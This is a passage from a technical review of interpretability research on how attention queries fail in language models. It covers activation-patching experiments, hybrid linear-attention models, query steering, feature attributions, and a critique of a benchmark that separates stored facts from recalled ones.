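To find the pointer, the researchers built a second story in which Carla comes first and pours tea. They copied the residual stream at the final colon from the second story into the first, one layer at a time. If the copied vector contained the answer, the model should output "tea". If it contained the pointer "first drink", the model should follow it in the original story and output "beer", which is wrong for both prompts. Copying at any layer from 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", and copying after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 tests. The second lookback must therefore happen between layers 52 and 56.

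Because the pointer and the address are copied from the same source, an error in the numbering can be harmless as long as it reaches both copies. When Prakash and colleagues swapped the numbers at the characters and containers themselves, the pointer and the address changed together and still matched, so the answer stayed the same. The answer changed only when they also froze the vectors at the drinks, which kept the old addresses in place.

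A swap test can fail when it changes only the pointer or only the address. Some stories stated whether one character could see what the other was doing. The researchers tried to change the answer from "unknown" to a drink by copying vectors from a story in which the character could see. Copying only the sentence about visibility worked at layers 10 to 23. Copying only the question and the tokens after it worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither worked alone, but copying both did. This is probably because, in those layers, copying only one leaves a pointer and an address that don't match, so the lookup fails.

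An investigator who swaps only the query in those layers sees no recovery and may conclude that the query was sound. Swapping only the keys gives the same misleading result. Recovery requires swapping both, which is the AND pattern, but here only because the two runs use different labels. A matched pair that keeps people and objects in the same order avoids the problem.

### Following a pointer back to its source

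The content of a query can also come from a match made at an earlier token. In the vision-language study by Gandikota and colleagues, the model searches for the star at the word "star" in the question, well before the colon where it gives the letter. At that word, 16 heads in layers 15 to 21 compare the word with the image and produce a pointer to the right panel. Sixteen "relay" heads at the colon, mostly in layers 19 to 23, then fetch the pointer, and later heads use it to form the queries that read the letter.

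The researchers tested the relay by swapping the pointer at "star" for one from another run. The model still followed the swapped pointer in 89.0% of cases when only the relay heads could read it, but gave its original answer in 99.8% of cases when everything except the relay heads could read it. A bad query at the colon could therefore come from a failed match at "star" or from a failed relay. An investigator can tell these apart by restoring the pointer at "star", and then restoring only what the relay heads read from it.

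Copying the whole residual stream at the colon showed the same sequence as in the drink stories. Up to layer 20, it changed almost nothing. At layers 23 to 29, it transferred the pointer, so the model still read from its own image but at the panel the other run pointed to. From layer 30, it transferred the finished letter. A diagnosis of the query has to use layers 23 to 29, when the pointer has arrived but the letter hasn't.

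When a question has several answers, the next query also depends on what the model has already written. In lists of letters, the vector at each comma records how far through the image the list has got. When that vector was copied from a run that had reached the fourth panel, the model continued with the first suitable panel after the fourth in 98.4% of cases. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model that skips or repeats an item may have formed its query from a wrong record of its progress.

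### The block that builds the query in hybrid models

In hybrid models, most layers replace ordinary attention with a more efficient operation, often called linear attention. A linear-attention layer maintains a fixed-size memory that it updates as it reads, instead of keeping a key and a value for every token. This memory is poor at exact recall, so hybrids retain some ordinary attention layers, and researchers have mostly credited those layers with retrieval. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) investigates what the linear layers contribute.

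Their main model, Qwen3.5-9B, has 32 layers in a repeating pattern of three linear-attention layers and one ordinary attention layer. Each prompt gave a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one word. When the researchers cut the network off after each layer in turn, it chose among the eight values no better than chance until they included layer 19, an attention layer they call the reader.

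They then tested each block of three linear layers in two ways. To remove a block, they set the output of its linear attention to zero at every token and changed nothing else in the network. To transplant a block's output, they ran a second prompt with the same dictionary but a question about a different word. They then copied the block's output at the last token from that run into the first. A successful transplant makes the model answer the second prompt's question.

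| Qwen3.5-9B | Accuracy after removal | Reader's attention to the right entry after removal | Answers redirected by a transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No block changed | 1.00 | 0.83 | – |
| First block ("Encode") | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Block just before the reader ("Address") | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

Removing the Encode block destroyed retrieval, but the block's output at the last token did not affect which entry the model retrieved. Zeng and colleagues replaced the block with a linear function of each token without losing perfect accuracy, so for this task it seems only to preserve the tokens' identities. The Address block's output determined which entry the model retrieved in 97% to 99% of cases across three prompt formats, but the model could still retrieve entries without that block. No other block redirected any answers.

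To check that the Address block works through the query, the researchers recalculated the reader's attention with either the query or the keys taken from a run without the block. In the intact model, the right entry received about 230 times as much attention as a typical other entry (a difference of 5.45 in log attention). Replacing only the query reduced the ratio to about 4, and the right entry came first in only about half of the prompts. Replacing only the keys reduced the ratio to about 120, and the right entry always came first. Removing the block therefore causes a query-side fault in the reader.

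The block gets the content of the query from its memory. Zeng and colleagues ran both prompts up to the second-to-last token, copied the memory of the three Address layers from one run to the other, and let the receiving run process its own last token. This redirected 99% of answers. Copying the block's input at the last token instead redirected no answers. The word to look up was evidently in memory before the model reached the last token, so a fault in this query could have begun anywhere in the question.

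### A right answer from a broken query

Removing the Address block cut the reader's attention to the right entry from 0.83 to 0.06, yet the model still answered every question correctly because two later attention layers, 23 and 27, retrieved the answer. According to Zeng and colleagues, the linear blocks after the Address block carry a weaker signal about which word the question asks for. Normally the stronger signal from the Address block dominates, so a transplant can mislead all three attention layers. Without that stronger signal, the weaker one is enough for layers 23 and 27 to retrieve the answer.

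The damage did show in the answer scores, where the right value's lead over an alternative fell from 23.8 to 11.6. But a lead of 11.6 still means odds of about 100,000 to 1, so a test that counts only right and wrong answers can't detect the damage. Since accuracy after a removal can stay high even when the query in one layer is completely broken, the investigator also has to record the attention on the target and the lead in the answer scores.

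Later layers compensate much more in some models than in others. The next table gives the results for six Qwen3.5 models. In the two largest, several blocks direct different readers, and the researchers had to remove or transplant those blocks together.

| Model | Accuracy after removing the Address block or blocks | Answers redirected by a transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.06 | 0.99 |
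| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.34 | 0.75 |

Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the last model has the most parameters and depends heavily on its Address blocks. It is also the only mixture-of-experts model of the six, and it uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. One such model is too few to show that the design is the cause.

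Compensation can also hide the effect of a good query. Granite4.0-7B, a hybrid from IBM, has two readers, each with its own Address block. Transplanting the first block's output moved the first reader's attention to the new entry but changed only 3 to 6% of answers, because the second reader still used the old query. Transplanting both blocks' outputs changed 90 to 100%. In a failed run, restoring only one reader's query could therefore leave the answer wrong even if bad queries were the whole cause. Testing one layer at a time can mislead in the same way. In Qwen3.5-9B, transplanting any single layer of the Address block redirected no answers, but transplanting all three together redirected nearly all of them.

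Zeng and colleagues also exchanged blocks between models, using linear maps to translate between the models' vectors. When they replaced the Address block of Granite4.0-1B with that of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the hybrid answered 92% of questions correctly, compared with 1% without any Address block. The same exchange in the larger pair worked well in one direction (94%) but poorly in the other (46%, against 75% for the intact network cut off at the same layer). The two families seem to build queries in similar ways, although they were trained separately and use different kinds of linear attention.

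These experiments used short dictionaries that the intact models handle almost perfectly, and the researchers caused the damage themselves. The results show where a query fault can arise and how it can stay hidden, but not how often real errors begin in these blocks.

### A name, a position or a finished answer

A vector could redirect an answer by carrying a name to look up, the position of the relevant fact, or the answer itself. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) designed a crossed test in which each possibility leads to a different answer.

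The test uses questions that need two facts from the prompt, unlike two-hop questions about facts stored in the weights. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, the model has to work out "Alice" before it can find the ball, because the question doesn't mention her. Kale and colleagues call this name the "key". In the attention formula, though, the name is the content of the query, and the key is the vector at the statement that Alice is in the garden.

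In the first story, the ball belongs to Alice, and she is in the office, as stated in row 14 of the prompt. The question in the second story is about a pen. There, Alice is in the garden, Bob is in the kitchen, and Carol is in the hall, with the fact about Bob in row 14. The researchers copied the last token's residual stream from the first story into the second at the input of one layer, then let the model finish.

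| What the copied vector contains | Answer that should gain |
|---|---|
| The name "Alice" | Garden |
| A pointer to row 14 | Kitchen |
| The first story's answer | Office |
| None of these | Hall (for comparison) |

The effect of each kind of content is the change in the score of its answer minus the change in the score of "hall". For the name, for example,

$$\kappa = \Delta \ell(\text{garden}) - \Delta \ell(\text{hall})$$

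where $\Delta \ell$ is the change that the copied vector causes in an answer's score before the final softmax. The subtraction removes anything that raises or lowers all the answers alike. The places also took turns in the different roles, so a model's general preference for gardens couldn't produce the result. The main tests used arbitrary codes and numbers instead of people and places.

In the hybrid Nemotron-H, a vector copied just before the last attention layer had an effect of 1.13 through the name and 0.36 through the row. These effects multiply the odds of the name's answer over the comparison answer by about 3.1, and the odds of the row's answer by about 1.4. The effects in Granite-H were similar (1.07 and 0.25). In Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer, the two effects were nearly equal at the input of layer 22 (0.86 and 0.87).

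A query can therefore contain both a name and a position, and some wrong answers may come from the position. This mixture also limits what a transplant can do. When the name and the row pointed to different answers in three hybrids, the name's answer ranked first among seven candidates only 28 to 39% of the time, above the 14% expected by chance.

### When the content of the query is usable

Kale and colleagues repeated the transplant at every layer of twelve models. In every model, the effect of the name was largest at the input of the layer that did most to turn the name into an answer, and fell across that layer. It fell to zero in the three hybrids where this was the last attention layer, but part of it remained in models with later attention layers.

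By contrast, a probe could read the name in Nemotron-H from layer 29, well before the effect peaked at layer 40, and in all twelve models it could still read it after the effect had fallen. A transplant into a prompt with different facts is a better test of whether the remaining layers can use the name, because the model has to look something up to produce the predicted answer.

Later layers can also restore the name after an attention layer has used it. In a hybrid model called Nano, the name's effect fell across attention layer 33, recovered mainly at linear layer 37, and fell again across attention layer 42. When the researchers removed the name before layer 33, layer 37 still supplied part of what layer 42 needed. An investigator who damages or repairs a query at one layer should check whether a later layer rebuilds it.

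Some hybrids can even do lookups without ordinary attention. In the linear layers of the hybrids in question, of a type called Mamba-2, the memory returns

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} \Big( \prod_{r=s+1}^{t} a_r \Big) (C_t \cdot B_s)\, x_s$$

at token $t$. Here $C_t$ acts as the query, $B_s$ as the key of an earlier token and $x_s$ as its value, while the factors $a_r$ make older entries fade. Kale and colleagues exchanged Alice's and Bob's places in the memory of the linear layers that follow the last attention layer, and left the query alone. If those layers look up Alice, the answer should move from the garden towards the kitchen.

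It did so in four of seven hybrids. In Nemotron-H, the odds of "kitchen" over "garden" rose by a factor of 2.7 on average, while exchanging two places irrelevant to the question changed the odds of the right place by a factor of only 1.06. The effect rarely changed the model's first choice, because the last attention layer had already put "garden" well ahead. Without that layer's contribution, the place from the altered memory overtook the right one in a further 22% of stories. So in these hybrids, a late lookup can go wrong even if every query in the ordinary attention layers is sound, and swapping only those queries won't reveal the failure.

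## Recognising a damaged or missing query

A swap needs a successful run to copy from, and sometimes there isn't one. Three signs can still suggest a damaged or missing query, but other faults can also produce each of them.

| Sign | Other possible causes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions get the same answer | Keys that don't identify their entries, one key that beats all others, lost text | Rerun with the full text, then probe for the name in the question on both sides |
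| Attention moves when the query changes | Changed keys, more rivals | Recalculate the scores with the original query and the same keys |
| The query lacks a feature that the right key contains | A feature that the analysis missed, or a head that matches on something else | Restore the feature in the query alone |

The evidence for the first sign comes from complete failures that arose on their own, while that for the other two comes from working models that researchers damaged or altered. The best-studied spontaneous errors, the outdated values in *When Context Changes*, suggest a problem mainly with the keys.

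### The same answer to every question

In *State Space Attention*, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained small transformers (19 million parameters) that read text one character at a time. They scattered statements such as "VAR abc = 41" through simple stories and ended each prompt with a question such as "?abc=". Each prompt contained 8 to 24 statements, all with different values.

The best of 24 training recipes solved 6 of 12 cases, which covered four versions of the task with three random seeds per version. A case counted as solved if the model got at least 99% of answers right. Failed models often gave a value from the passage, but the value didn't depend on which variable the question named.

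One test used 64 questions about eight passages to compare a failed checkpoint (a copy of a model saved during training) with a successful one. The successful checkpoint answered all 64 correctly. The failed one gave the same answer to different questions about a passage and got 8 right, which is the expected score for a model that repeats one of the values asked about in each passage. Random guessing among eight values would also average 8, so accuracy alone doesn't reveal the fault.

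The transformer kept the whole passage, so lost text can't explain this failure. Lost text can explain similar failures in the memory-limited models that Çakar and Pehlevan trained on the same task, because those models' remaining errors were concentrated in prompts where the model had discarded every chunk containing the needed statement.

Someone with access only to a model's answers can run a similar test by asking about each entry in a document, then changing the document's values and asking again. If the answer changes with the document but not with the question, the model is using the text but ignoring the question. If it changes with neither, the answer probably comes from the model's weights.

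### Why a constant answer does not prove a bad query

Write the query for a question about name $n$ as $q_n = c + u_n$, where $c$ is the average query over all questions and $u_n$ is the part that depends on the name. The lead of entry $i$ over entry $j$ is then

$$s_i - s_j = \frac{c \cdot (k_i - k_j) + u_n \cdot (k_i - k_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The same entry wins for every question if the first term always outweighs the second. This can happen in three ways:

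- The name never reached the query, so $u_n$ is close to zero. This is a query-side fault.
- The keys don't record which value belongs to which name, so $u_n$ has nothing to match.
- One key fits the average query so well that the name makes no difference.

The usual test, swapping in a query from a successful lookup, can't distinguish these cases in the failed checkpoint because it has no successful lookups. It gave the same output every time, which was right 8 times and wrong 56 times. A query from the successful checkpoint can't be used either, because that checkpoint has different weights.

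Probes can partly distinguish a bad query from a bad key. Earlier heads have to copy the name both to the final "=", where the model forms the query, and to the value, where it forms the key. If a probe can read the name at the value but not at the final "=", the query is probably at fault. In the reverse case, the keys probably are. If the probe can read the name in both places, the head may still fail to use it in one of them. To check for a single dominant key, the investigator can delete the favoured entry and see whether the answers begin to depend on the question.

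Çakar and Pehlevan didn't run these tests, but they found that more training on ordinary stories fixed the failure. With 998 million characters of stories instead of 73 million, and the same amount of retrieval training, the number of solved cases rose from 6 to 12. The network was therefore large enough for the task. But training changes the query and key weights together, so this result doesn't show which side was at fault. The failed checkpoint clearly ignores the question, and a query-side fault is only one possible cause.

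### Attention that moves when only the query changes

Steering in query space provides a much cleaner experiment. A researcher averages a head's queries over prompts that show some behaviour, subtracts the average over prompts that don't, and adds the resulting vector $r$ to the head's queries with strength $\lambda$. The score of token $i$ becomes

$$s'_i = \frac{(q + \lambda r) \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}} = s_i + \frac{\lambda\, r \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

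Since only differences between scores affect the softmax, the ratio of two tokens' attention shares becomes

$$\frac{a'_i}{a'_j} = \frac{a_i}{a_j}\, \exp\left(\frac{\lambda\, r \cdot (k_i - k_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Adding a vector to the query changes the attention weights only if the vector has a component along some difference between keys. In the locker example, the query for Ben's code was (0, 2, 0, 1), and all three keys had a 2 in the fourth position, which marks a code. Adding (0, 0, 0, 3) to the query raises every score by 3 and leaves Ben's share at 96%. Adding (2, 0, 0, 0), the direction for Ana, raises only Ana's score, so her code and Ben's each get just under 50%.

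*Don't Lose Focus* measured how such steering affects retrieval in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers steered the model towards wrapping its whole response in quotation marks, then gave it needle tests of increasing length. The table shows retrieval accuracy without steering, with ordinary query steering, and with steering that uses a projection to protect important tokens.

| Context length | No steering | Query steering | Query steering with projection |
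|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 2,000 tokens | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 4,000 tokens | 99.8% | 89.1% | 95.0% |
| 8,000 tokens | 98.3% | 81.7% | 92.1% |
| 16,000 tokens | 97.8% | 72.6% | 88.2% |

At 16,000 tokens, steering lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points. The normal model received the same text, with the same competing items, so neither missing content nor length alone explains the loss. The queries may also have been damaged at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, despite the near-perfect results, because later layers can compensate for a bad query.

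Dilution plausibly explains why the damage grows with prompt length. Suppose the target scores 12 above every rival and steering cuts this lead to 10. With 1,000 rivals, the target's share of attention falls from 0.99 to 0.96. With 16,000 rivals, it falls from 0.91 to 0.58. A query fault can therefore show up only in long prompts and be mistaken for a length problem. To tell the two apart, the investigator has to restore the original query without shortening the text.

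The long-context evidence comes from one model and one formatting task. The steering also acted on every layer, while the derivation holds only for a single head with fixed keys. Once a steered head retrieves something different, it changes the residual stream from which later layers compute their queries and any keys at the same positions. The experiment therefore shows that altering queries can break retrieval, but some of the damage may have reached the answer in other ways.

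### When the model reports that information is missing

Query damage can also look like missing content. In another experiment, the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B towards seeking power and gave it 100 school mathematics problems. In one problem, a pizza delivery cost $15 and the task was to find the total with a tip of one fifth. The model answered that the problem didn't include the cost of the pizza.

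| | Correct answers | Wrongly reported missing information |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 75% | 0% |
| Query steering | 53% | 11% |
| Query steering with projection | 70% | 1% |

A model's statement that the document doesn't mention something is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent. Searching the saved prompt shows whether it is there. Such statements account for at most half of the 22 points of lost accuracy, so the rest must come from other kinds of error caused by damaged queries.

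Attention shifted as expected. For each head and each generated token, the researchers identified the few tokens that together received 80% of the attention in the normal model. With somewhat weaker steering on ordinary tasks, their share of attention fell by at least 10 percentage points in 31% of cases, compared with 10% of cases with the projection.

### Removing the harmful part of a steering vector

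The projection follows from the formula for the attention ratio. The researchers collected the difference $\Delta k$ between the key of an important token and that of an unimportant one, for many such pairs in ordinary text, and averaged their products into a matrix:

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta k^\top \Delta k], \qquad \mathbb{E}[(\Delta g)^2] = \frac{\lambda^2}{d_k}\, r\, \Sigma\, r^\top$$

Here $\Delta g$ is the change that steering causes in the gap between the two tokens' scores. The main eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are the directions in which a change to the query does most to move attention from important to unimportant tokens. If $U$ contains these directions as columns, the method replaces $r$ with

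$$\tilde r = r\,(I - U U^\top)$$

It removes enough directions to cover 90% of $\Sigma$, and does so only in the 20% of heads most at risk. In the locker example, the differences between Ben's key and the other two are (−4, 4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, −4, 0). Removing both directions from the vector (2, 0, 0, 0) leaves about (0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 0), which raises all three scores equally, so Ben's share returns to 96%.

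In the needle test at 16,000 tokens, the projection prevented about 62% of the loss. To check whether it simply weakens the steering, the researchers tested it on another task, steering the model towards truthful answers. They measured ordinary ability as average accuracy on common sense and mathematics tests.

| | Truthfulness score | Ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1 | 72.9% |
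| Full steering | 65.6 | 29.3% |
| Steering shortened to the projected length | 64.5 | 36.4% |
| Steering with projection | 64.1 | 62.6% |

Shortening the vectors in the same heads by the same amount helped little, so the direction of the change to the query mattered more than its size.

These results suggest a general test that recalculates the attention shares with the original and altered queries while keeping the keys fixed. The test matters most when an instruction such as "answer in one sentence" comes before a document, because the instruction can then change the document's keys as well as the final query.

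*Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) is harder to interpret because it also changes both the queries and the keys. It trains a separate vector to add to each, so that a head attends more to relevant passages. The key vector cancels in the softmax only if it is added after the rotation that encodes position. If it is added before, the rotation turns it by a different angle at each token, and the scores can shift by different amounts. An improvement from both vectors together therefore can't be credited to the query alone.

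### Splitting a score into pairs of features

A more direct approach is to look at what the query and the key contain. Kamath and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few features. Suppose that the vector at the reading position contains features $u_a$ with strengths $f_a$, and the vector at token $i$ contains features $u_b$ with strengths $g_b$. Ignoring normalisation and the encoding of position, the score splits into one term for each pair:

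$$s_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b\, (u_a W^Q) \cdot (u_b W^K) \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

The bias is a constant part of the autoencoder's reconstruction, and the error is what the features don't reproduce. Unlike the numbers in a query or key, these terms don't depend on the choice of coordinates inside the head.

A small term still doesn't show whether the query or the key is weak. The next table splits the score of Ben's code in the locker example into two products, one for the match on the name and one for the match on "code". The score is half their sum.

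| | "Ben" in query | "Ben" in key | Name product | Code product | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good run | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Weak query | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Weak key | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The product of query strength and key strength is the same in both failed runs. Only the individual strengths differ, so the investigator has to measure each one separately and compare it with its value in a successful run.

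A head can also match several pairs of query and key features at once. When a passage about "Aunt Mary Sue" ends with "Aunt Mary", Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sue". A "Mary" feature in the query matches a "token after Mary" feature in the key, while features for the names of aunts and uncles match each other separately. Losing one feature from the query may therefore weaken a lookup without making it fail.

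In another experiment, removing a feature from the query did change the answer. Given the French for "The opposite of 'small' is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "grand" (big). When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features on the query side of the heads involved, the model began to predict words close in meaning to "small", such as "peu" and "faible". These answers were still related to "small" but were no longer its opposite. However, suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar, smaller effect, so this kind of answer doesn't identify the query as the cause. A broken lookup in general doesn't either, since removing a feature from the keys was enough to break the "Aunt Sally" completion.

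### A worked attribution

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) applied the method to an oddly behaving head in the same model. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head gave 0.87 of its attention at "Ivory", the start of "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", though nothing about the word itself explains this.

The largest term in the attribution paired an Ivory Coast feature in the query with a Zambian feature in the key. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written Zambian features into the residual stream at "a".

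The head appears to attend to mismatches. In 98% of 185 test sentences, each with four cities from one country and one foreign city, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. If the head does attend to mismatches, the query from "Zambia" should give the word "a" much less attention. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell to 0.08. The word "a" comes before the country's name, so its key can't have changed, and the query must have caused the drop.

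The explanation is incomplete, though. When Luger and colleagues also substituted 51 other African countries, the median attention was 0.27. Much of the fall from 0.87 therefore occurs even with countries that don't match Zambia either, so it must depend on something particular to "Ivory Coast".

Attributions for single examples can also suggest rules that are too broad. An early head in the same model links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, and its feature pairs suggested that it would do this for all years from 1000 to 1999. When each year was tested, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Researchers should therefore check how a head behaves on similar inputs before treating a missing feature pair as evidence.

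The terms for one token add up exactly to its score only because they include bias and error terms. Kamath and colleagues don't report how much of a typical score is error. In a multiple-choice example, unexplained error also kept them from tracing how the model had formed the "correct answer" feature that attracted the query. Each set of terms covers one query and one key, so to explain why the target lost, the investigator has to repeat the calculation for the rival tokens and compare the results.

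### Finding the directions where queries and keys match

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid the need for a trained autoencoder. They begin with a feature they want to find, such as the name in the question. For each query $q$, they take one key $k^+$ that matches it in this feature and one key $k^-$ that doesn't, with everything else the same on average. They then multiply every number in the query by every number in each key, average the products over many examples, and subtract:

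$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q^\top k^+] - \mathbb{E}[q^\top k^-] = U S V^\top$$

Anything unrelated to the match contributes equally to both averages and cancels. In the locker example, every key has the same number for "code", so only the numbers for names remain. The last step, a singular value decomposition, gives the directions that encode the feature in queries (the columns of $U$) and in keys (the columns of $V$), and $S$ shows how many of these directions matter.

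In single attention heads trained on artificial data, the method found the right number of directions as long as the head had enough dimensions to keep the features apart. With too few dimensions, the features overlapped and the count was wrong.

Lee and colleagues then studied Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on prompts that place nine objects in lettered boxes and ask where one of them is. A head can find the right box by the object's name or by its place in the order. A head represented the order in two or three directions and the name in nine or ten. When the researchers swapped the right key's components along these directions with those of another box's key, attention moved towards the other box. Swapping both sets moved most of the attention, while swapping random directions had a negligible effect.

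They changed only keys, so the experiment confirms where matching happens but doesn't show what a damaged query does. The same directions can nevertheless be used to examine a query. Projecting it onto the order directions, and then projecting what is left onto the name directions, divides it into three parts, and the score divides in the same way:

$$s_i = \frac{q_{\text{order}} \cdot k_i + q_{\text{name}} \cdot k_i + q_{\text{rest}} \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

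In one example, the order part of the query wrongly raised the score of box B, and the name part wrongly raised that of box A. These mistakes arose spontaneously in a working model, but they occurred inside one head, and Lee and colleagues don't link them to a wrong answer. The softmax can hide them completely if the correct box's score is still far enough ahead.

The third part of the score is what the two features leave unexplained. It matters for a diagnosis only where it differs between the target and its rivals. Lee and colleagues show it for each token in their example but don't summarise its size over many prompts. They also found that swapping the keys' components along five category directions in filter heads moved much, but not all, of the attention to the wrong item, so these heads must match on other features too.

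### Checking that the missing feature matters

An undamaged query can still have a low value for a feature. The autoencoder may have left the feature in its error term. The head may find the entry by its order, so the query needs little information about the name. With contrastive covariance, if the directions for two features overlap, the result also depends on which feature the researcher projects out first.

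The investigator first checks whether the same head's query contains the feature in successful runs on similar prompts. If it does, the investigator can add the feature to the failed run's query at the strength it has in those runs, without changing the keys. Adding a random direction of the same length serves as a control.

If the answer recovers only when the feature is restored, the query lacked something the lookup needed. None of the feature or steering experiments has applied this test to an error the model made without intervention. They show that a missing feature or a misdirected query can break a lookup, but not how often this happens in practice.

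## Testing whether a fact is stored in the weights

A text search shows whether a fact was in the prompt. Facts from training are harder to check, because nobody can search a model's weights for a sentence and most developers of large models don't publish their training data. Even if the fact is in the training data, the model may not have retained it. A failure to answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing from the weights, either. *From Storage to Access* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers trained facts into a model themselves and the model still couldn't produce them.

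To test whether a model has stored a fact, we can ask for it in several ways. If any prompt gets the correct answer without giving it away, the model had the fact stored. Tulving and Pearlstone gave students category names as cues for recalling words, so they estimated how many of the words the students could have guessed. Tests on language models need a similar check for guessing.

### Stored facts and known facts

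*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a benchmark designed to separate facts that a model lacks from facts that it fails to recall. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. One of these facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another band.

| Purpose | Task | Right answer |
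|---|---|---|
| Storage | Complete the Wikipedia passage, cut off just before Paterson's name | Paterson |
| Storage | Answer a question placed after the same passage | Paterson |
| Knowledge | Two direct questions in different wordings, without the passage | Paterson |
| Knowledge | Two reversed questions in different wordings, without the passage | Love and Money |
| Recognition | The same four questions with four options each | Paterson or Love and Money |

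A direct question asks for the name that comes later in the passage, and a reversed question asks for the one that comes earlier.

Thirteen models answered every question eight times, and another model graded the answers. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as stored if the model passes at least one of the two storage tasks, and as known if it passes all four knowledge questions. They tested storage without letting the models reason first, because a model that reasons might work out the answer from other facts. They tested knowledge both with and without this reasoning, which they call thinking.

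| Model | Stored | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, stored 95 to 98% of the facts by this definition. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26 to 34% of all the facts despite having stored them. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall without it, compared with less than 20% of the facts that failed the storage test.

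Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the most and least visited fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the stored facts, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. They conclude that strong models store rare facts, and that errors now come mainly from failed recall.

### Different pass marks for storage and knowledge

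Storage requires one success in two tasks, while knowledge requires four successes in four. This alone produces a gap. Suppose that a model passes any question about any fact with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that the Wikipedia passage makes no difference. Then

$$P(\text{stored}) = 1-(1-p)^2, \qquad P(\text{known}) = p^4$$

With $p = 0.8$, the model would appear to store 96% of the facts and know 41%, even though it can retrieve every fact equally well with and without the passage.

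Real questions about the same fact aren't independent. If the two wordings of a question always pass or fail together, only the direct and the reversed question count, and the known rate becomes $p^2$, or 64%. Under this assumption, a published storage rate of $S$ implies $p = 1 - \sqrt{1-S}$, and the published known rate should be $p^2$ if the passage doesn't help. For the popular and rare facts, the last column gives the known facts as a share of the stored ones, which should also equal $p^2$.

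| | Stored | Implied $p$ | Expected known | Observed known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 0.86 | 74% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 0.78 | 61% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 0.72 | 52% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 0.51 | 26% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, popular facts | 99.5% | 0.93 | 86% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, rare facts | 94.5% | 0.77 | 59% | 63% |

A calculation that assumes no difference in access comes close to the main result for the strongest models. It also reproduces the pattern for rare facts, which is a small gap in storage and a large gap in knowledge. Rare facts are clearly harder for the model, but these figures don't show that the difficulty is in recall.

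The gap could still be real despite the close match. The two storage tasks use the same passage, so a model will often pass or fail both. GPT-5's true success rate on each storage task could then be nearer 95% than 78%, and the gap in access would be real. Some facts are also easier than others, so a model's answers to questions about the same fact tend to be right or wrong together, which shrinks the artificial part of the gap. The overall rates can't show whether the gap is real or artificial. A fairer test would compare one storage task with one direct question and apply the same pass mark to both.

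Calderon and colleagues repeated their analysis with other pass marks for each question, up to 99% of answers right, and reached the same conclusions. This doesn't answer the objection, because they still required one success to count a fact as stored and four to count it as known.

The storage tasks may also overestimate how much a model has stored. The passages average 116 words before the missing name, which can narrow the choice of names considerably. The researchers tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess from the passage, but a model may be better at such guesses than they expected.

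The objection doesn't undermine the gains from thinking, because they compare the same four questions under the same rule, so GPT-5's rise from 61.8% to 84.1% is a real improvement. In the models trained to reason, thinking also made right answers more consistent across the eight attempts, so the gain doesn't come only from more varied guesses. The 40 to 65% recovery rate is less informative because it depends on the four-out-of-four rule. If the two wordings always agree, raising GPT-5's success rate from 79% to 92% in each direction is enough to recover more than half of the unknown facts.

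### Reversed questions and recognition

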